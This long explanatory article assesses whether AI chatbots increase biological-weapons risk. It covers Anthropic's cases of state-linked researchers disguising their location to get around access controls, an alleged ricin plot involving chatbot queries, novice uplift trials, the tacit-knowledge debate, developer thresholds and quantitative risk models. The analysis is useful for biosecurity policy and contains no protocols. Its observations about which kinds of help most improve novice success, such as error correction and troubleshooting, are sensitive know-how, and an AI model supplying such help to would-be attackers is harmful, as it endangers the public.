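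Weber may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. Much of the work in the five cases is the kind that scientists do for ordinary reasons. Virologists study how bird flu adapts to mammals so they can recognise a dangerous strain early, and pharmacologists study venoms because some make good drugs. Armies also want to protect their soldiers from infectious disease. A virus project at a military laboratory is a reason to look more closely, as Anthropic did, but many such laboratories would have nothing to hide.

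Concealment is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic does not serve the countries in question, so anyone there who wants to use Claude, including an honest cancer researcher, has to disguise their location. The scientist's request for vague progress reports is harder to explain this way, though researchers also hide details from rivals and patent lawyers.

Anthropic says that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, because a sophisticated one would make the work look beneficial. This is probably true, but it also means that innocent-looking research cannot clear a scientist of suspicion. If guilty-looking conversations can't settle the matter either, reading more conversations won't settle it. Information from outside the chat would help, such as who pays for the work, who inspects the laboratory and whether the results appear in journals.

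Weber also makes a policy argument that doesn't depend on whether these particular people are guilty. He says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and concludes that AI companies should deny those countries' researchers access to such capable models. Someone who accepts his premise could support the ban while believing that most of the researchers it affects are harmless, though it would prevent some medical advances. Anthropic chose caution because missing a real weapons programme could have severe consequences.

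Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Fewer than half, then, raised serious questions, and even those were not necessarily weapons work. Anthropic looked only where it already had reasons for concern, so the figures can't show how common harmless work is among biologists in general. They also leave out any research effort that the company failed to connect to one of these institutions.

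Anthropic takes its cases as evidence that research efforts with military potential, linked to states of concern, routinely get around its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude. That conclusion seems about right. The cases also differ from the usual fear about chatbots. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey in which national security experts saw the chief threat in lower barriers for less skilled actors and states. The users in Anthropic's cases already had laboratories and scientific training, and they mostly wanted to save time.

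### The alleged plot in India

The clearest allegation that someone used a chatbot while preparing a mass poisoning comes from India. On 7 November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor who was carrying pistols and ammunition, according to The Federal's *Ricin terror plot*. The New York Times dates the arrest to August. Police accused him of preparing ricin, a plant poison, and of scouting crowded places in three cities as possible targets. They also arrested two alleged accomplices.

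India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026 and later charged all three men. It alleges that they worked for handlers abroad linked to the Islamic State group, and that the doctor had turned his home into a secret laboratory, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*. In August 2026 a court refused him bail. According to Chavda (2026), in *અમદાવાદ*, the judge reasoned that a practising doctor must have known how serious the poison was, and that the home laboratory and the illegal pistol showed his intentions. The bail ruling did not decide whether he was guilty, and the charges had not been tested in court when IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* described them.

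It is also unclear how far the preparations got. Police said the doctor had obtained equipment and begun the first processing steps, but in the days after the arrest they were still trying to find out whether he had made any of the poison.

The chatbot's role is the least certain part of the case. A lead investigator told the New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had looked for information that was already online, and Google said that it did not know enough to comment. If the charges are true, a would-be mass poisoner turned to a chatbot for advice, but without the conversations it is impossible to say whether the answers made him more capable. He had a medical degree, and the agency says that handlers guided the three men, so he might have got just as far with a search engine.

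In November 2026, a North Carolina man sued OpenAI, claiming that his wife had used ChatGPT to plan his poisoning, according to Akila News' *પતિને ઝેર આપવાના કાવતરામાં ChatGPT નો ઉપયોગ!* (2026). He had fallen seriously ill in September 2025. No court has tested his claim. The alleged poisoning had a single target, and many other questions about poison may also concern harm to one person rather than mass casualties.

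### The MI5 warning

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in his annual speech that of all the misuses of AI, he would give the most weight to biological weapons. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he worries AI could give unsophisticated attackers dangerous knowledge if its safeguards fail, and that it could generate new pathogens. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, whose job includes separating, in his words, "the bluster from the realities" (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*).

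McCallum also said that the biological risk was "not yet realised", which may be more informative than the warning that newspapers led with. MI5 sees intelligence that the public doesn't, and a security chief who wants people to take a threat seriously has a strong reason to mention a real case if he can. McCallum said that his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he described no such case involving a biological weapon.

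McCallum's statement can't rule out a plot that MI5 has missed, or one in a country where it has few sources. It is also little reassurance about the future. He pointed out that many terrorists over the past 25 years have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons and have found them hard to get. For most of that time they had no chatbots to ask, and the chatbots of 2026 are much better at biology than those of 2024.

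## Do chatbots make people better at dangerous biology?

Novices with chatbots do much better on written biology problems than novices with only the internet. The advantage is much smaller in a real laboratory, where the largest trial so far found no statistically significant advantage. That trial used mid-2025 models, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

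Companies often respond to alarming chatbot answers by saying that the information is already public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said something like this about the conversations that scientists shared with the New York Times, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The best way to find out whether chatbots add anything to public information is an uplift trial.

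### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign people without relevant training to a group with chatbots and the internet or a control group with only the internet. People who choose to use chatbots may be more patient or more technically minded than people who don't, but random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups. If one group does far better, the chatbots are probably the reason.

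This design directly tests the objection that chatbots only repeat what a search would turn up. If that is true, the two groups should do about equally well.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they assign a harmless task that needs similar skills and has a measurable outcome, such as whether a sample contains enough of the right product. The difficulty of the task also matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that a trial can't detect uplift if nearly everyone in the control group succeeds. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, there are too few successes to compare.

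### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

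The control group of 76 people could use Google, YouTube and scientific journals, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial came closer to measuring the models' full capabilities than the help people could get from the public versions.

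The tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method, find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

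Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The results for the separate tasks were more favourable to the chatbots:

| Task | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
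| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Most experts had expected a very different result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the control group and 27 percent of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. They may have forgotten what it is like to be a beginner, although 17 people are too few to support firm conclusions about virologists in general.

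### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

A significance test measures how surprising a result would be if the chatbots had made no difference. In that case, four successes in the chatbot group against five in the other group would not be surprising at all, but the same result would also not be very surprising if the chatbots had helped moderately. If two more people in the chatbot group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead.

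Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate. Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the two success rates at 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected the tasks to be much easier, and chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group would succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17.5 percent. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against the very large effect that many experts expected, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

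Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which uses results on each task to inform the estimates for the others while allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that chatbots would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5 percent. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but the most reasonable reading is still that chatbots probably helped a bit.

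People with chatbots also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them succeeded than people without chatbots. The result for the steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early advantage can show up again at later steps.

The researchers acknowledge several limits to the study. They supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so passing all three core tasks did not show that a participant could do the whole job alone. Participants chose which tasks to attempt and when, which makes the comparisons for single tasks less reliable.

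In other ways the trial may understate the danger. Someone determined to cause an epidemic could keep trying for years, not just for 156 hours. Many participants also used the chatbots poorly. Forty percent never uploaded a photograph of their work, even though the models can interpret images. But people who uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, so this may not have mattered much. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

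### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a more striking result. Researchers asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the task, compared with one of the five without.

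With only ten people, that apparent threefold uplift could be due to chance. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded either way, random assignment would still put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26 percent of the time. The results after a second attempt are harder to use because the paper's figures for the control group are inconsistent. By then, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the control group, but its account of who succeeded when adds up to two.

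*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study and concludes only that the results are consistent with uplift. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear. The study is more useful for its observations of how people worked with the chatbots. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to fix that problem, but some participants complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

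### Much better answers at the computer

The strongest evidence that chatbots do more than repeat public information comes from tasks done on a computer, or "in silico". Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, worked with SecureBio on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026). The study compared novices with and without chatbots on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Some problems were exam questions and others required programming, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

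Chatbots raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, making them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Its 95 percent interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

Novices with chatbots outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong and gives credit only for choosing every correct statement and no wrong ones. Novices scored about 5 percent with the internet and about 28 percent with chatbots. Experts with the internet, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, scored about 22 percent.

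These results count against the claim that chatbots add nothing to a web search. The control group had access to the same public internet but mostly failed to find the answers or to recognise them. Much of the help may have come from correcting mistakes. The study, which used another AI model to classify the written answers, found that access to chatbots increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points. Only 12 percent of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, so participants may not have noticed how much it helped them.

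The study also has weaknesses. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, answered most of the exam questions, alternating between working with and without chatbots. Another 47 did the longer tasks. Some participants had experience testing or prompting AI models, which most novices lack. On one long virology task, people with chatbots scored 53 percent and people without them scored 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, the exception supports their general finding, since it suggests that chatbots helped on other tasks mainly by leading people to the right information.

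They also report that 89.6 percent of the participants with chatbots did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but a lack of complaints is weaker evidence than a test of the safeguards would be.

### Why the two kinds of result diverge

Part of the explanation is that exam questions are written by people who know the subject and have already included the relevant details and the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory with a dish of dying cells may not know which details are relevant, or even that the cells are dying. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also not know what follow-up questions to ask.

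Even on desk-based tasks, a person who ignores a chatbot's good advice or asks it for the wrong thing brings the score down. On most of the tests in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored higher than novices with access to models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55 to 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test on their own, about twice what novices with chatbots achieved.

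Mistakes also cost more in a laboratory. Getting half the questions right may be an excellent result on a hard exam, but one bad choice can ruin an experiment and the person may not discover it for days. Novices in the written study were also badly overconfident. When people with chatbots said they were 100 percent sure of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. (People without chatbots were right about 35 percent of the time.)

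Bad advice seems to have caused many of the failures in the Active Site trial. Joe Torres, one of its senior authors, told the paper that the chatbots often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, went through the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. They published their analysis in November 2026 as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026).

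Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right materials and general method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, and poor lab work seemed to explain the other failures. But many had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, only 29 people had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41 percent.

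This is good evidence that some of the failures came from the chatbots' advice rather than the novices' laboratory technique. It doesn't show that the other 27 would have done equally well with a correct plan, since the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. They conclude that a new trial could show more uplift. That is possible, but novices with better advice on one part of one task would still have to do the rest of the work.

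Newer benchmarks resemble laboratory work more closely, but they still fall short of it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to check whether a model's plan for assembling DNA would work, but it does not measure whether the model improves anyone's results in the lab. It also tests only a single request and reply, whereas a real user could report a result and ask what to do next.

### Is tacit knowledge the main barrier?

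The laboratory results matter so much because of a long-running disagreement about tacit knowledge. If amateurs can't make biological weapons because they lack it, a chatbot with textbook knowledge gives them limited help. If it is easy to acquire, or a chatbot can put it into words, much of the protection people have been counting on may not exist.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, thinks the need for hands-on laboratory skill remains a serious barrier. He told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Part of the difficulty is working out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change, which a textbook alone cannot teach. The Active Site trial strongly supports his view. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and half of them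 could use the best chatbots, but about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching it than after reading about it.

There is some evidence that models are weaker at laboratory tasks that require tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of which approach is most likely to work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on changing and correcting laboratory procedures, finds that they do worse on such tasks but comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence.

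In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge and may have created a false sense of security. They point out that a Norwegian ultranationalist completed a series of complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and that scientists have described in considerable detail how to produce contagious viruses. From these examples they list what a person needs to succeed at a technical project, and they argue that a language model can put those things into words. They then asked three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

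The argument is weakest where it assumes that accurate guidance makes a user successful. Brent and McKelvey could tell that the models' answers were right because they already knew a great deal of biology. Active Site tested whether beginners could act on such answers, using newer models, and most of them failed. The bomb-maker is a single case that attracted attention because he succeeded, while extremists who fail and give up go unstudied. His work was also chemistry, which doesn't require keeping living cells healthy for weeks.

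But the trial also contains the best evidence for Brent and McKelvey's view. Growing human cells is supposed to be a classic case of tacit knowledge, because it depends on careful sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye. Yet 55% of the people who had only the internet succeeded. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges the assumption that people need a mentor to learn such skills.

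Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio make a more careful version of the sceptics' argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object to using the term "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Learning to troubleshoot new kinds of failure takes years by their estimate, and they accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier for novices.

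This breakdown fits the trial fairly well, since many novices taught themselves a basic skill but very few completed the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues also point out that American universities award more than 100,000 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences each year and that even high-school students learn to engineer bacteria. Most of those people could ask a teacher for help, though, which someone secretly making a weapon could not do.

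The answer depends most on their further claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, an amateur mostly needs patience, and chatbots could be dangerous without supplying much expertise. If a real attempt would almost always run into unfamiliar problems, the need for judgement would stop most amateurs, at least until chatbots can supply that too. The Active Site trial cannot settle this, because its tasks were a stand-in and the participants never tried to put the whole process together. A more realistic trial would be too dangerous to run.

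### How developers turn results into thresholds

Developers have to make decisions about their models before the dispute is settled. They use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stricter safeguards apply.

The Active Site trial comes close to testing OpenAI's "High" threshold, which requires meaningful help to novices relative to the tools of 2021. Its control group could use the internet but not AI tools, which is roughly what people had in 2021, and its mostly student participants resemble the people with a basic technical background that OpenAI has in mind. But the trial can't settle whether the models of mid-2025 met the threshold, because OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful". Someone could reasonably call a 1.4-fold improvement meaningful, but nearly all the participants still failed.

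Developers have relied more on ruling danger out than on demonstrating it. As long as models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, a company could argue that they were unlikely to turn a novice into an expert. That argument no longer works. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score can't prove that a model is dangerous, as the laboratory trial showed, but it removes this reason for thinking the model is safe. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to develop biological weapons. The changes were a precaution and did not reflect a finding that the models give that help.

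Anthropic has also run its own uplift trials, in which people plan how to acquire a biological weapon but do no laboratory work. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in these trials contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules in 2025. Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for significant help with known chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 for help with novel weapons that could do even more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2.

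A model could save a capable team months of work without enabling it to do anything new, and deciding when faster work amounts to a new capability is partly a matter of judgement. Trials with novices don't help much with that decision. METR says trials with expert teams will be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define and the work needs closer oversight. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift for experts comparable to Active Site's.

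Large trials are also too slow to run before every release. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests companies run on each model. Money is not the main obstacle, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks.

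The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial later shows that its model makes people better at dangerous biology. It would not work for open-weight models, because people can download and keep them. METR makes the same point about any release that a developer cannot undo.

Forecasters don't expect a repeat of the trial to produce very different results. After learning the 2025 results, those surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction that 7 percent of novices with chatbots would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 percent by 2030. They had badly overestimated the chatbots the first time and may now have overcorrected. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many participants had been working from a bad plan.

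## How much could uplift change the risk of a mass-casualty attack?

Estimating a number of deaths from a success rate in a laboratory trial requires several more assumptions. Published estimates suggest that chatbots that greatly improved novices' skills would make a human-caused epidemic two to seven times as likely in a given year. The number of deaths is much less certain, because the estimates start from a baseline risk that nobody can measure.

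### A simple risk model

The usual model multiplies three things:

expected deaths per year = people who try × chance that each succeeds × deaths per success.

A chatbot most obviously affects the chance that an attack succeeds. It might also affect how many people try, by encouraging them or by making an attack look feasible. And it might help a skilled user make a deadlier weapon, which would raise the number of deaths per successful attack.

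As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 people a year try to start an epidemic and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 0.1 percent. If chatbots raise each person's chance to one in 10,000, the yearly chance rises to about 1 percent. If each success kills a million people, expected deaths rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a year.

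The chatbots would add 9,000 expected deaths a year, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts would still fail. In nearly every attempt, the chatbots would make no difference to the outcome, so someone observing these people would conclude that chatbots are almost useless for starting epidemics.

A trial with 150 participants, about the size of Active Site's, could not detect this change. With 75 people in each group, the expected number of successes would be 0.00075 without chatbots and 0.0075 with them, so more than 99 times out of 100, nobody in either group would succeed. Reliably detecting the tenfold increase would take more than 100,000 people in each group.

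Trials use easier tasks than a real attack, so someone must judge how well success at those tasks predicts success in an attack. For instance, the average gain may be small even if the few people who were already close to being able to carry out an attack gained a lot.

### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025) tried to make that judgement explicit in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. He considered a single scenario, in which one to five people, not acting for any organisation or state, make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose epidemics because few other weapons could kill so many, and lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could increase their chances the most.

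His model splits the usual three factors into six: how many people have the money, what share could make a virus in a working laboratory, what share of those would manage the practical side without getting caught, what share would want to, how likely a released virus is to start an epidemic, and how many people it would then kill. He estimated each factor from case studies, interviews, surveys and comparisons with better-documented events such as bomb plots and high-value heists.

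He then asked what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is a trial in which AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is an AI-assisted attack plan that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates, with arrows showing how they change in this scenario.

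| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (no change) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In the baseline, about 89,000 people worldwide could do it, and the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. In the AI scenario, 981,000 people could do it and the chance is about 1 percent a year, with an interval from 0.15 to 13 percent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people find a more dangerous virus, expected deaths would be about 52,000 a year.

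The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because PhDs, the group most willing to try, only double their success rate. Part of the sevenfold increase comes from willingness rather than skill, since Righetti assumes that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try once they knew that AI could help them. That assumption is plausible, but no laboratory trial could test it. Multiplying his other central figures without it gives an increase of between four and five times.

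Willingness is also the factor with the least evidence. Righetti looked for past attackers who might have pursued an epidemic if they had been able to, and estimated that there were roughly two in 30 years. He compared this with rates of other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. The experts and forecasters he surveyed often gave much higher numbers, up to 100 per million a year for the PhDs. He gave little weight to the answers he thought unreasonable. He may well be right, but if willingness in every group were ten times higher than he thinks, the final risk would also be about ten times higher.

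Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month's work on such a weapon, only about 16 percent would continue for six months and 4 percent for two years. Most of the novices who would succeed today are among the few who persist. To raise the overall success rate by much, a chatbot would have to help people who give up after three to six months succeed before they quit, which is much harder than speeding up someone who would have succeeded anyway.

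The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations. The average would be higher because a small number of simulated worlds have an enormous risk. Multiplying his 0.15 percent by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic already gives 3,750. A decision-maker who cares about expected deaths should use the average, so the headline figures probably understate the risk his assumptions imply.

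Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their medians were close to his: a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. They had read his draft, including his reasoning, before answering, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for his estimates. The reviewers also disagreed with each other so much that some of their ranges didn't overlap.

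Nobody has shown that AI has crossed the first threshold, and the Active Site trial found no gain of that kind. But Righetti's estimate leaves out organised groups, states, chemical weapons and agents that don't spread, so the total risk from AI misuse must be higher. He concludes that a model past the thresholds would justify targeted safeguards but not overreaction, given how many people die of other preventable causes.

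### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Righetti also drew on this survey. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that estimate would change if AI reached various abilities by early 2026.

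The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 percent, which rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting exam on which novices with chatbots outscored experts. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI would not match the team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

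Some evidence suggests that the experts' forecast has not risen to 1.5 percent. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for the Active Site trial, after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. This was a different panel answering a slightly different question, and some of its members may not have heard about o3. But the first group may also have considered more than the ability they were asked about. Someone who expects an ability in the 2030s and is told to imagine it in 2026 will probably imagine AI advancing faster in every other way too, which would account for some of the extra risk they forecast.

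The experts' median forecast of the risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and 1.5 percent if AI passed an exam, even though the first scenario sounds far more dangerous. Forecasts this rough can show that experts expect AI to raise the risk several times over, but they are not precise enough to make the difference between 1.25 and 1.5 percent meaningful.

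If half of non-experts could make the virus, the experts thought two measures together would cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, removing about nine tenths of the increase. Companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, and major economies would require makers of synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen their customers and orders. The estimate assumes that both measures are in place and work reasonably well, so it doesn't predict the effect of adopting only one.

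After learning the result of the Active Site trial, the 65 forecasters who took a second survey lowered their median forecast from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of the chatbot group succeeded and 5 percent of the control group did, a fivefold uplift. Their median forecast in that case was 0.7 percent, little more than double the 0.3 percent they gave for a new trial with no large uplift.

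In the simple model, a fivefold increase in everyone's chance of success would multiply the risk by five. The forecasters' smaller increase makes sense if they thought most of the risk came from sources other than novices. Their question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and a chatbot that trains novices doesn't make accidents at professional laboratories more likely. If novices account for about a third of the present risk, a fivefold improvement in their chances would raise the total risk by roughly as much as the forecasters estimated.

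### Aum Shinrikyo and the missing skill

Both sides of this argument cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the sarin attack in Tokyo. According to Righetti, it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. People with graduate training led its biological programme, which tried several times to produce biological agents, including anthrax, and failed each time. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with help from insiders. Some of the members they interviewed were on death row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

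The reassuring interpretation is that a lone attacker with a chatbot won't succeed where a rich organisation with trained scientists failed. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), who study biological weapons, argue more generally that if such weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have developed them. Living organisms change and react to handling, so making a weapon from one takes a long period of trial and error, and the skill this requires is a bigger obstacle than obtaining the materials.

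But Aum may have lacked only skill. It had money, equipment, time and the intent to kill many people. An adviser who could examine a failed batch and explain what had gone wrong might have helped the cult more than another $60 million. On this reading, a similar group could be more dangerous than Aum if someone supplied the skill it lacked.

The cult's success with chemistry helps a little in choosing between these readings. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports remarks by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, at the launch of the first edition of his study. He said that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". If he is right, Aum's biologists lacked the kind of knowledge that text conveys worst. That favours the reassuring reading, at least for chatbots that can only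 describe what to do. His point is less reassuring about chemical weapons, because a good recipe would help trained people a lot. The forecasts above leave out chemical attacks, presumably because they would kill far fewer people.

Aum's failure in the early 1990s is a single case and isn't conclusive, because laboratory methods have become easier since then and the cult may have failed for reasons peculiar to it. The wider record is thin but consistent with that failure. Righetti cites a database with 48 cases of individuals trying to obtain a biological agent, of whom ten succeeded, and a study that counted nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Some people can apparently obtain an agent, but almost none of them can do much harm with it.

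### Novices or experts?

Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist with a chatbot is much more likely to succeed than a random person with the same chatbot and motive. Tests by AI companies have found that models speed up experts' research but tend to confuse novices with vague answers and flattery. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. Anthropic's five cases also involved trained scientists, although nobody has shown that any of them meant harm.

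One reason to worry about novices is that there are so many of them. Righetti's model has more than 1,000 people without a biology PhD for every person with one. Novices also have more room to improve. If a fifth of the PhDs can already make the virus, perfect help could multiply the number who can by at most five. The graduates start at 1 percent, so perfect help could multiply their number by 100.

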